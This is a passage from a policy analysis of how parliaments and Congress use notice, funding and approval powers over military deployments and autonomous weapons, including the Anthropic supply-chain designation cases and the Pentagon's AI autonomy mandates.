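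The Act provides a simplified procedure for deployments of low intensity and importance, such as sending a few soldiers to scout a possible mission. The government explains why the deployment qualifies, and the president of the Bundestag circulates the request. If nobody objects within seven days, the Bundestag counts as having consented. According to a Bundestag paper on minority rights, a parliamentary group or 5% of the members can instead demand that the whole house take up the request. In the present house of 630, 5% is 32 members.

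The German procedure works like an American waiting period until someone objects. Members of Congress who object then need to pass a law that can survive a presidential veto, whereas 32 members of the Bundestag can require the government to win a majority vote before the soldiers leave.

In the Act's first ten years, the Bundestag rejected no requests, possibly because the government asked only for missions it knew would pass. The Dutch advisory council says that German governments consult members intensively before submitting a request, and that members can ask for limits on the mission at that stage. It adds that the resulting agreements tend to survive changes of government.

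A chancellor can also use the threat of the government's collapse to put pressure on parliament. In November 2001 Gerhard Schröder combined a vote on sending troops to fight terrorism with a vote of confidence in himself. Members of his coalition who disliked the deployment had to choose between accepting it and bringing down their own government, and he won with two more votes than he needed.

### The committee that buys the drones

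The Bundestag's budget committee must also approve each defense contract worth more than €25 million. The Bundestag agenda *Tagesordnung 21. und 22. Sitzung* lists such contracts individually, including an order for 115 mobile field kitchens, and names members from government and opposition parties to report on each. Since the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling, US law can't give a congressional committee this kind of power.

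The committee's power helped delay armed drones in Germany by almost five years. In 2017 the Social Democrats, the junior partner in Angela Merkel's coalition, refused to approve a lease of Israeli Heron TP drones because they could carry weapons. The committee approved the lease in 2018 without the weapons, after the coalition agreed that the Bundestag would debate the law and ethics of arming the drones before any decision to do so. The defense ministry held that debate in 2020, but the Social Democrats still refused to approve the weapons. After the 2021 election they joined a new coalition that agreed to arm the drones, and in April 2022 the committee released the money.

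Contract approval gave the Social Democrats a specific point at which they could refuse. Their refusal was effective because they were in the governing coalition. An opposition party casting the same votes would have lost.

A newer purchase is more closely related to autonomy. In February 2026 the government planned to buy loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving into a target, from the German companies Helsing and Stark Defence. Arab News' *Germany to order strike drones worth $638 million* (2026) put the first orders at €536 million, within a framework of €4.3 billion. The budget committee approved the purchase but capped the two contracts at €1 billion each, and any orders above the cap will need its approval again (Table.Media's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026)). The cap allowed the first orders to go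 ahead in full but cut by more than half the amount the ministry could buy without further approval.

IMI, a German group that campaigns against militarization, complained beforehand that politicians were debating whether the drones worked but barely discussing whether Germany should have attack drones. The spending cap is consistent with that complaint because it limits the number of drones but not how much they may do without an operator.

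Some of the committee's influence may show up in contracts that are removed from its agenda. On 4 November 2026 it had seven large contracts before it, according to CPM Defence Network's *Bundeswehr* (2026), and approved six, worth almost €1.5 billion (hartpunkt's *1,5 Milliarden Euro* (2026)). The six included weapons for the Heron TP. Großwald's *Bundestag Budget Committee Clears Six Bundeswehr Projects Worth Nearly EUR 1.5 Billion* (2026) reported that the seventh, for Spike-ER2 missiles, was taken off the agenda. Members may have objected to it, or the ministry may not have finished the paperwork.

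### Treaties and wars in Britain

Britain has a report-and-wait rule for treaties. Under a 2010 law, ministers must lay a treaty before Parliament and wait 21 sitting days before ratifying it. If the House of Commons votes against ratification, a minister can explain why the government still wants the treaty, which starts another 21 days. The Commons can block the treaty indefinitely by voting against it each time, and nobody can veto its vote. The House of Lords can only make a minister explain. It did so in January 2024 over an asylum treaty with Rwanda, which the government ratified three months later.

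The Commons did not vote against any treaty in the law's first decade, although its power under the law is, on paper, far stronger than anything Congress has over arms sales. Ministers control most of the Commons' timetable and don't have to schedule a debate before the 21 days run out. They also normally have a majority. The rule exempts nonbinding memoranda, a common form for defense cooperation, and ministers can bypass it in exceptional cases.

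Only a convention governs military action, which developed after the Commons voted on invading Iraq in 2003. Governments accepted that members should have a chance to debate an operation before it begins, except in an emergency. In August 2013 David Cameron asked the Commons to support the principle of strikes on Syria, lost by 285 votes to 272, and dropped the plan that night, although the vote had no legal force.

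Later governments bypassed the convention. In August 2015 a British drone killed a British member of the Islamic State in Syria, where the Commons had not approved strikes, and Cameron told members about it 17 days later. In April 2018 Theresa May ordered the bombing of Syrian chemical-weapons sites without a prior vote, which she might well have lost because she led a minority government. Rutte, in a similar position, had made concessions, but Dutch practice gave him no easy way to avoid a vote. A legislature's power to defeat a plan can encourage the executive to act before the legislature can vote.

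### What did the Lords ask to be told?

In 2023 the House of Lords, the UK Parliament's unelected chamber, set up a committee on AI in weapon systems. Its report that December called for a larger role for Parliament in decisions on autonomous weapons, according to the UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. The UK Ministry of Defence replied two months later in *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024).

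| What the committee asked for | What the ministry answered |
|---|---|
| Yearly figures on defense spending on AI | No promise of figures; it was exploring ways to estimate them |
| Proof to Parliament that legal reviews of AI weapons work, with thresholds for a new review | A general description; a new review "would be appropriate" after a material change |
| The ethics panel's terms, membership, agendas and minutes, and a yearly report | Terms, membership and the minutes of six meetings "shortly"; options for regular reporting under study |
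| Enough time and information for Parliament to scrutinize AI policy | Agreement in principle; classified matters through "appropriate mechanisms" |

The ministry also promised a rulebook on dependable AI in early 2024 and published the main part that November. It sets out how the armed forces should manage AI but creates no duty to notify Parliament about a particular weapon.

The ministry's most consequential refusal was probably its decision not to define fully autonomous weapons. The committee wanted a definition worded almost the same as the Pentagon's, but the ministry argued that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning such weapons. Without a definition, Parliament can't ask for a list of the weapons that meet it. Congress can at least ask about weapons that meet the Pentagon's definition, despite arguments over who applies it.

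When the Lords debated the report in April 2024, the minister, the Earl of Minto, said the government had agreed with their advice to proceed with caution (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024)). Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* said the government had merely confirmed a course it had already chosen. The ministry had little reason to offer more, because the Lords can't remove a government and the government had a majority in the Commons.

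### Do stronger parliaments keep countries out of wars?

Cross-national research has mostly covered troop deployments, because many more parliaments vote on those than on weapons. The Dutch advisory council cites a count showing that 17 of the 28 countries then in the European Union required parliament's consent to deployments. In nine of those 17, the consent was both binding and required in advance. In the 11 countries that didn't require consent, parliament was hardly involved. Counts of formal powers can understate the influence of parliaments such as the Dutch one, which comes from political practice.

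Dieterich, Hummel and Marschall, in *Parliamentary War Powers*, sorted 25 European parliaments into five groups by the strength of their war powers, from very strong to very weak. They then compared each country's group with its part in the 2003 Iraq war and found a statistically significant association between strong parliamentary powers and low involvement.

The result is suggestive, but it rests on one unusually unpopular war. The veto may also not explain the result, since a country wary of using force is likely both to give its parliament a veto and to stay out of wars. *External Threat and Democratic Institutions* adds to this concern with its finding that, among 49 democracies from 1989 to 2004, those facing greater external threats were significantly less likely to give parliament a veto over military missions. Parliaments may therefore have the most formal power in countries whose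 governments have the least reason to fight.

One vote outside that sample of 25 is stronger evidence of parliamentary influence. In March 2003, Turkey's government asked parliament to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil. The ruling party held a large majority, but the motion got 264 votes, three fewer than it needed, and the troops had to take another route. Parliament clearly changed the policy, but it used a power of approval, which goes well beyond a right to be notified.

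Unlike the United States, these countries mostly deploy forces to operations led by others, so a refusal may withhold only one frigate or a few hundred trainers while the operation continues. Dutch and German coalitions also give small parties leverage that American parties rarely have, and a study of 25 or even 49 countries can't easily separate the effect of a legal duty from that of coalition politics. *Parliaments in Security Policy* (Mello and Peters, 2018), a review of the field, says researchers still know little about how parliamentary involvement affects security policy, especially across a wider range of countries and policies.

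## What happens when a notification duty is ignored?

An American administration that ignores a notification duty usually risks no more than a lawsuit, a cut to part of its budget, or a senator blocking its nominees, whereas a Dutch cabinet that hid a deployment from parliament could lose office. Courts rarely help, because judges tend to treat a report to Congress as a matter for Congress. In 2026, after the AI company Anthropic sued, a judge did hold a defective notice against the Pentagon, but she had stronger grounds for her ruling. Another court upheld a parallel decision against the company.

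### Who can sue over a missing report?

Anyone who sues in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could repair. A member of Congress who never receives a report has trouble showing such an injury, because the loss falls on Congress as an institution and not on the member personally.

In 1999 a group of members of Congress led by Tom Campbell of California sued Bill Clinton, claiming that he had violated the War Powers Resolution by joining NATO's air war against Yugoslavia. The D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case, and the main opinion held that the members lacked standing (Silberman, Randolph and Tatel, 2000). A year before that ruling, the same court had reasoned similarly about a program that Clinton set up by executive order. It left the dispute to politics because Congress could end the program if "a sufficient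 number in each House" wanted to. But that often requires the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

The Justice Department's *Legal Assessment of the War Powers Resolution* (1993) concluded that a court would probably find no issue it could decide under the resolution as written. It also concluded that Congress could probably amend the resolution to let courts rule on whether a president had met the reporting duty, though not on whether he had to end the fighting.

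People outside Congress can often show an injury, but not that a better report would repair it. In 1986 Congress approved a compact that let citizens of Micronesia and the Marshall Islands live and work in the United States. Congress also required a yearly report on how the migration affected Hawaii and American territories such as Guam, and promised to act "sympathetically" if they suffered. The executive sent a report in 1989 and then nothing for seven years. Guam, Hawaii and the Northern Mariana Islands sued in November 1995, and a district judge ordered fuller reports that gave their data sources, methods and assumptions.

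The appeals court reversed that order in *Carlotta Leon Guerrero v. William J. Clinton* (Rymer and Browning, 1998). The judges reasoned that only Congress could compensate the islands, and that it had no obligation to consider the report or act on it. They quoted a 1988 decision that warned of "flooding an already over-burdened judicial system with failure-to-report cases". They also distinguished the dispute from a Supreme Court case about whaling, in which an official's certification that a country was endangering a conservation program automatically triggered sanctions. A court could review a refusal to certify because certifying had a legal effect, whereas the report on the islands had no such effect.

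The islands lost their suit, but it may have led to better reporting. Ten months after they sued, the government sent a report covering the missing years, and it reported annually after that. But Congress had already voted aid for Guam in 1995 without a recent report, while it was in regular contact with the officials who owed it one. A court order for better reports could not have made Congress act.

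The yearly list of autonomous weapons required by section 1066 has the same legal weakness. No approval depends on it, and no sanction follows if it is wrong. A judge might be more willing to order the Pentagon to send a missing list than to assess one it had sent, since the 1988 and 1998 decisions both concerned the quality of delivered reports. The plaintiff would still need an injury that the list could remedy, and it is hard to think of one.

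### Inspectors general dismissed without notice

Some notice duties protect identifiable people. The president may remove an agency's inspector general but must tell Congress 30 days beforehand and give detailed reasons specific to that person. Law & Crime reported that Congress tightened the rule in 2022 because Donald Trump had dismissed several inspectors general in his first term with no explanation beyond a loss of confidence.

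On 24 January 2025, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, they received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". Congress did not receive the notice or the reasons that the law required. Eight of them sued, including Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general.

Judge Ana Reyes ruled on 24 September 2025 that Trump had obviously broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the fired inspectors general. She called the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach" and did not think it had caused the irreparable harm that an injunction requires (GovExec, *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides*, 2025). If she reinstated them, Trump could notify Congress and remove them again 30 days later.

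The ruling measures the harm of ignoring a notice duty by the length of the delay that notice would have imposed. The plaintiffs lost 30 days in office, and a court can compensate for that with money. The ruling doesn't consider what Congress might have done in those 30 days. Senators could have objected to a particular dismissal. The White House might also have struggled to write 17 separate justifications and dismissed fewer people. But a judge can't easily base an order on either possibility when the president needs no cause to remove an inspector general.

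The government argued that the president did not have to wait 30 days after giving notice, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. It also argued that the limits interfered with his constitutional power to dismiss officials. Reyes postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court ruled on Trump's attempt to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission. By late July 2026, eighteen months after the dismissals, the docket showed no appeal and nobody had received any relief. She told both sides then to prepare for a final round of motions.

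The case also affects other notice duties, because inspectors general are among the few people who can check compliance from inside the executive branch. An inspector general, for example, counted the arms transfers that fell below the reporting thresholds. If the Pentagon granted waivers for autonomous weapons and sent no notices, its own inspector general would be well placed to find out.

### Six identical letters about Anthropic

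Congress gave the Pentagon a more demanding notice duty in 2010, when it worried that foreign suppliers might plant faults in military computer systems. The law, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a company that poses a "supply chain risk" from supplying sensitive systems. The law defines this as a risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system.

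Before excluding a company under section 3252, the Secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also notify the appropriate committees of Congress, explain the risk and his reasons, and say which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Unlike an autonomy waiver, an exclusion is unlawful until he has notified the committees.

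On 27 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He wrote a four-page justification on the first working day after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Michael is also one of the four officials who can request a waiver for an autonomous weapon.

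Hegseth also sent six identical letters to congressional committees, asserting that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available without discussing any. One obvious alternative was to use the ordinary procurement process to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had offered to help with.

Anthropic sued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin suspended the designation in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). She found that the designation was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, and that the Pentagon had "flouted procedural safeguards required by Congress". No administration had applied the designation to an American company before.

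Lin made her ruling final five months later, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By then she had the Pentagon's record of the decision, which contained no more about alternatives than the letters did. She concluded that Hegseth had stated that there were no alternatives without making the reasoned determination the law required. The letters' lack of detail broke the notice rule, and it was also evidence that nobody had done the reasoning the notice was supposed to describe.

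The Pentagon argued that the procedural errors were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision and Congress had not asked for more information when it got the letters. Lin replied that Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information, and that Congress's silence after a defective notice "does not indicate what it would have done if briefed as required".

Reyes had reasoned almost the opposite way about the inspectors general, assuming that Trump would dismiss them again after giving notice. Part of the difference comes from the legal tests. The inspectors general had to prove irreparable harm, whereas the Pentagon had to show that its errors clearly made no difference. The powers also differ, because a president needs no particular grounds to remove an inspector general, while a Secretary can exclude a company only if there is a real supply chain risk and no alternative.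 A duty to explain those findings is therefore more likely to expose a decision that should not have been made.

### How much was the defective notice worth?

Anthropic would have won in California even if the letters had had no defects. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the company's open insistence on contract terms did not fit the statute's definition of sabotage, and that the Pentagon's reasons were implausible and kept changing. The Pentagon's risk assessment came from Michael's office, although department regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

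Anthropic could not have won as much on the notice defect alone. The Pentagon asked Lin to send the designation back for correction but leave it in force in the meantime. She refused, and distinguished three decisions in which the D.C. Circuit had done that after finding only procedural errors. Those errors concerned notice to the designated groups and companies, not to Congress, but courts would probably treat a defective notice to Congress the same way. If Hegseth's only mistake had been leaving out the paragraph about alternatives, he might have kept Anthropic excluded while his staff wrote it.

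The lawsuit made the letters public. The Pentagon gave Anthropic the documents behind the designation only after the company sued, when it filed the whole record on the court's public docket. The committees that received the letters had apparently not pressed for the missing discussion. But the excluded company stood to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, so it had a reason to compare the letters with the statute line by line.

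Neither order affected the Pentagon's policy on how it may use AI. Lin emphasized that the department could choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. She stopped a penalty that went much further, including Hegseth's instruction that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

The government appealed the March injunction within a week, according to Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026). A final judgment normally makes such an appeal moot. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August ruling too.

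Hegseth had issued a second designation on the same day under a different law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, and challenges under that law go straight to the D.C. Circuit. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the company again alleged retaliation, weak reasoning and procedural violations. Anthropic did worse in this court, which refused in April to suspend the designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war.

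On 25 September 2026 the court rejected Anthropic's challenge. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Hegseth had stayed within his powers under the statute and the Constitution, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

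Two courts reviewed designations that the same official signed on the same day against the same company, and they disagreed about whether he had broken the law. The statutes differ, but that makes it no easier to explain why the courts disagreed on the constitutional claims. The outcome also shows a practical limit on what a plaintiff gains from a notice duty, since the other designation remained in force even after Lin set aside the one whose notice was defective.

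| Case | Who sued | Purpose of the notice or report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia, 2000 | Members of Congress | To inform Congress of a war already under way | Dismissed for lack of standing |
| Guam and others, 1998 | Governments of affected islands | To inform Congress yearly | Court refused to judge the report |
| Inspectors general, 2025 | Dismissed officials | To give Congress 30 days before a removal | Violation found, no reinstatement |
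| Anthropic in California, 2026 | Excluded supplier | To explain an exclusion before it took effect | Exclusion set aside, mostly on other grounds |

These cases partly support the idea that a notice duty has more force when an injured private party can invoke it. The inspectors general and Anthropic both got a judge to say that officials had broken the notice rule, which members of Congress and the islands could not do. But an injury only gives a plaintiff standing to sue. Anthropic also benefited from a law that made notice a condition of the decision, required specific reasons and limited when the Secretary could act. The inspectors general had a law with the first two provisions, but they still didn't get the relief they most wanted.

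The autonomy mandates offer a plaintiff very little by comparison. The company that makes a drone benefits when officials waive its review, so it has little reason to sue. A rival may lose a sale, but it would struggle to show that the loss was caused by a missing notice that the committees should have received 30 days later. The people most at risk from a badly tested weapon may be foreign civilians or the soldiers using it, and neither group is likely to learn of the missing notice or persuade an American court that sending it would have protected them. Since a waiver is valid without the notice, a judge who found a violation would have no obvious reason to cancel the waiver.

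### Withholding money

Congress can withhold money without going to court, and even the executive's lawyers generally accept its right to do so. In its 1993 assessment, the Justice Department doubted much of the War Powers Resolution but stated without qualification that a law cutting off funds for an operation would be constitutional.

The FY2026 NDAA uses a small funding fence to obtain information. It withholds a quarter of the travel budget of the Secretary of Defense's office until the department gives the armed services committees several overdue documents and unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. Lawmakers chose money whose loss would annoy the Secretary without depriving any military unit of fuel or ammunition, so members who support the strikes could also vote for the restriction.

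The fence's design limits its effect. If the office spends evenly through the year, the available three-quarters lasts from 1 October until the end of June, so the restriction has no effect on the Secretary for nine months. Officials can also slow their spending or defer some trips, and the restriction covers only one year's money. Because the fence depends on delivery rather than quality, a late report of stock paragraphs would probably release the money as well as a good one would.

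In December 2025, the month the law passed, the Pentagon privately showed members of the armed services committees the video of the first strike, which took place on 2 September. This was a concession, since Hegseth had resisted releasing it. But the law demands much more than a viewing of one strike, and its funding restriction was only one source of pressure. News reports that the military had fired again on survivors of that strike had alarmed members of both parties, and the administration might have shown them the video even without the restriction.

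A fence, which withholds money until a required report arrives, is most useful when the executive wants the money more than it wants to keep the secret. A Secretary would probably give up some travel money before revealing something that could end a favored program. Withholding the program's own money would give the Secretary a stronger reason to report, but the program's supporters would then oppose the fence.

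Breaching a spending restriction can also have legal consequences. In the Bergdahl exchange, a spending condition let GAO calculate how much the Pentagon had unlawfully spent. Officials who knowingly violate the Antideficiency Act can in theory go to prison, but apparently nobody has ever been prosecuted under it. In the Bergdahl case, the Justice Department, which would have had to prosecute, had approved the exchange.

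### Nominations, subpoenas and hearings

A senator can delay a nomination until the administration hands over information. In June 2020 Chuck Grassley, a Republican, blocked two of Trump's nominees and demanded to know why Trump had dismissed two inspectors general. The wider dispute led to the stricter notice rule of 2022.

After Trump ignored that rule in 2025, Grassley and the Democrat Dick Durbin wrote to him asking for the missing reasons. The Senate then began confirming replacements. By the time of Reyes's ruling, it had approved Cheryl Mason as inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs, replacing one of the eight plaintiffs. A majority of senators could have refused to fill any of the 17 posts until Trump sent the notices. That would have required no new law or lawsuit, but would have meant a quarrel between Republican senators and a Republican president.

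Blocking nominees can also hurt a department without changing its policy. For about ten months in 2023, Senator Tommy Tuberville held up hundreds of senior military promotions to protest a Pentagon policy that paid travel costs for troops seeking abortions. Officers could not take up new commands, and members of his own party eventually opposed the holds. He gave up most of them in December, and the Pentagon kept the policy.

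Committees can subpoena a report or the official who failed to send it, but an administration that resists can delay compliance for most of a presidential term. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019. He testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office. A subpoena for a waiver notice might move faster, because the committee could name the document and cite the law requiring it, but the committee would first have to know that the waiver existed.

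Hearings are quicker, and Feinstein's data suggest they modestly reduce the chance that a problem returns, but they require a committee chair who wants to hold them. In all of these cases, the political penalty for ignoring a duty depended on whether members of the president's party would impose it.

### The president's constitutional objections

Administrations that ignore a notification duty usually argue that the Constitution lets them interpret it narrowly, rather than admit to ignoring it. They often say so in advance in a signing statement, a comment the president issues when signing a bill. Courts give these statements little weight, but the officials who carry out the law read them.

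When Joe Biden signed the FY2022 NDAA in December 2021, he objected that some of the reports it required would ordinarily include highly sensitive material, such as intelligence sources or military plans. He said the Constitution gives the president authority to prevent the disclosure of such material because the president is responsible for national security. But he acknowledged that congressional committees have legitimate oversight needs and, rather than refusing to report, said he would assume Congress wanted the reports delivered in the usual way, with protection for the most sensitive information.

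The argument has some force because a president commands the armed forces and may know that a leak would get people killed, while hundreds of members and staff might see a report. But if the president alone decides what is too sensitive, a committee can't tell whether he has left out an intelligence source or an embarrassing decision. Congress has also protected secrets for decades through classified annexes and restricted briefings, so there is usually an option between full disclosure and none.

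Presidents have also objected to the timing of notice. In first-term signing statements, Trump wrote that he understood requirements for advance notice of military actions to apply only where notice was feasible and consistent with his exclusive powers as commander in chief. In December 2013, Barack Obama had signed the law requiring 30 days' notice of prisoner transfers, but warned that its restrictions would be unconstitutional in some circumstances because the executive had to be able to act swiftly in negotiations with other countries. Five months later, his administration exchanged five prisoners for Bergdahl without waiting the 30 days.

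That sequence is a reason to treat signing statements as warnings. Obama's statement identified the provision and the kind of situation in which he would not follow it. Congress could have responded with a narrow exception for emergencies, perhaps with secret notice to a few leaders, which would have made a complete failure to notify harder to defend.

The objection about timing hardly applies to the autonomy mandates, because a letter sent after a waiver can't slow a military operation. The objection about secrets is more relevant, since describing a new weapon could help an enemy defeat it, but Sections 1061 and 1066 largely address this by allowing classified annexes. An administration could still send a notice on time and omit the reasons for the waiver from both the letter and the annex, as Hegseth's letters omitted the alternatives to excluding Anthropic. A company would be unlikely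 to sue over the omission, so the committees would have to notice it and ask.

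## Have the autonomy mandates changed Pentagon policy so far?

No public evidence shows that any of the three autonomy mandates has changed a Pentagon decision. Between January 2023 and early December 2026, the executive branch pushed the military to adopt AI faster, mostly through memos, contracts and reorganizations that the mandates don't cover. In June 2026 the president ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09. A new version would require the Pentagon to brief Congress, but none seems to have appeared. The mandates have therefore had few known chances to affect policy.

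### The record since January 2023

| Date | Executive decision | Notice owed under the autonomy mandates |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2023 | Revised Directive 3000.09 | None; Congress had not yet passed the mandates |
| 9 January 2026 | AI strategy memo, with "any lawful use" contract terms | None |
| 27 February 2026 | Order to stop using Anthropic's products | None |
| 5 June 2026 | Presidential memorandum (NSPM-11) ordering a new version of the directive within 90 days | None until the directive changes |
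| June 2026 | Single manager for unmanned systems | None |
| 30 September 2026 | Plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command | None |
| Late September and 5 November 2026 | Memos to speed up counter-drone weapons | None, unless a weapon went through senior review or got a waiver |

The table leaves out approvals and waivers for individual weapons, which the mandates do cover, because the Pentagon does not disclose them.

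The Pentagon used to disclose more, though no law required it to. In March 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the directive's senior review, according to DefenseScoop. Michael Horowitz confirmed before the 2023 revision that this was still true, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. In May 2022, eight months before the revision took effect, he also gave Breaking Defense some details of it.

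The Pentagon stopped answering questions about specific weapons at about the time the new directive came out. On 30 January 2023, officials told groups affiliated with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that they couldn't comment on individual systems, Breaking Defense reported. That August, a senior Pentagon expert told DefenseScoop that reviews under the new directive had begun but that the details were classified. Around the same time, the department launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones within two years, although its deputy secretary said these were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons.

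Outsiders had known that no weapons had been reviewed, but they no longer knew the number. In December 2024, Section 1066 gave the defense committees, but not the public, a legal right to this information. If no weapon needed review in the directive's first decade, a short first yearly list in 2025 could simply mean that few weapons qualified.

### Any lawful use

Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued his AI strategy memo on 9 January 2026, nine days after the first yearly report was due. The memo aimed to make the military an "AI-first" fighting force, and one of its projects, Swarm Forge, was to test and scale new ways of fighting with AI, according to Shephard Media's *US pledges to become "AI-first warfighting force"*. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes the memo's view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

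The memo also required AI suppliers to let the military put their models to "any lawful use". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) adds that the memo implied the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The memo did not amend Directive 3000.09, approve a weapon or waive a review, so the autonomy mandates did not require the Pentagon to notify Congress of it.

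The contract term still matters for autonomy because the department can revise its own directive. A supplier that agrees to any lawful use has probably agreed in advance to whatever a later version permits.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic later asked how the military was using its Claude models, and officials began to worry that the company might object to some uses, according to press accounts summarized in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Pentagon then asked its AI suppliers to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused, though it was reportedly willing to adapt its rules except on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might prove critical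 to national defense, but that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation, on which two courts later reached different conclusions. The military had up to six months to move to other suppliers.

The Congressional Research Service notes that, as of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon. The company and the Pentagon were fighting over permission for a possible future use. A contract clause that allows a future weapon would not appear on the yearly list. Congress could follow the dispute because the two sides conducted much of it in public, and then because the company sued.

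### The order to rewrite the directive

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June, gave Hegseth until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09. Its text doesn't settle whether the new version should be looser. The White House told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make sure that AI systems are reliable, steerable and controllable. The update has to "respect the chain of command", which could mean keeping a commander responsible for each attack or stopping suppliers from interfering.

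The same memorandum contains a reporting duty that resembles section 1061 but does not involve Congress. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, but an agency head may grant an exception for up to a year. The agency head must then personally report it in writing within 30 days to the president's advisers on national security and on science and technology. Section 1061 sets the same deadline, but waivers for autonomous weapons have no maximum length. The president evidently thinks notice after the fact is useful, and he can dismiss an agency head who ignores his advisers' questions about an exception.

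Members of Congress learned of the planned rewrite about three months before its deadline because the White House published the memorandum. Section 251 would have entitled the committees to a briefing only after the change. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, sent Hegseth six questions and requested answers by 26 June. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk that an adversary would trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians to get American forces expelled from the host country. He also asked whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory. His letter cites the directive and NSPM-11 but not section 251.

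He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week, before his deadline had passed.

### Did the Pentagon deliver what it owed?

Five news and web searches on 6 December 2026, 94 days after the president's deadline for rewriting DoD Directive 3000.09, found no new version. The searches did not include the Pentagon's directives website, so the department could have reissued the directive without publicity. That seems unlikely, because it announced the previous version in a press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, and reporters and advocates have been waiting for this one. On 24 July, Tan still treated the rewrite as pending.

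The same searches found no sign that the Pentagon had briefed Congress on a change to the directive. If the directive has not changed, no briefing is due, because section 251 requires one within 30 days of a change, not of the president's deadline. If Hegseth had issued the new version on 3 September, the committees should have been briefed by 3 October.

NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex within the same 90 days. If officials put new rules on autonomy in the annex and left the directive unchanged, they could argue that section 251 did not apply.

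The public record does not show whether the committees received the first yearly report, which was due on 31 December 2025. The Congressional Research Service described the reporting duty in April 2026, as did Basumallik and colleagues in July, but neither was checking compliance and neither says whether the Pentagon had complied. The December searches were for the directive, not this report. Section 1066 does not require publication, so the absence of a public copy does not prove that the Pentagon failed to deliver the report.

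**Waiver notices.** No notice under section 1061 is publicly known either, with the same limits on the evidence. The duty to give notice has existed only since December 2025. The United States was at war with Iran for part of that time, so an official who wanted to claim urgent military need could have cited the war. But the military may have most wanted supervised weapons that defend ships and bases, which need no waiver because they are exempt from review.

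In the same defense law, Congress also told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found no public material, as of 30 June, showing whether the committee existed. This was despite the committee not being a secret weapon, and despite a March letter to Hegseth in which Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked for a staff briefing about it. If outsiders can't establish whether the Pentagon has formed a committee, they can hardly treat the lack of a public record about weapons as evidence of a breach.

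The evidence on the directive is stronger than the evidence on the reports because the Pentagon normally publishes the directive, whereas a defense committee may receive a waiver letter and never mention it publicly.

### Decisions the mandates did not reach

The most serious known failure of military AI in 2026 involved software that the directive, as usually read, does not cover. Early in the Iran war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school. Maven, a system that analyzes intelligence and proposes targets, had drawn on old information, according to Baker in Small Wars Journal (2026). The site had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest. Baker complained that people had failed to update a database, while others had built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal. *The New Yorker* had reported that an operator needed four clicks to go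 from identifying a target to destroying it.

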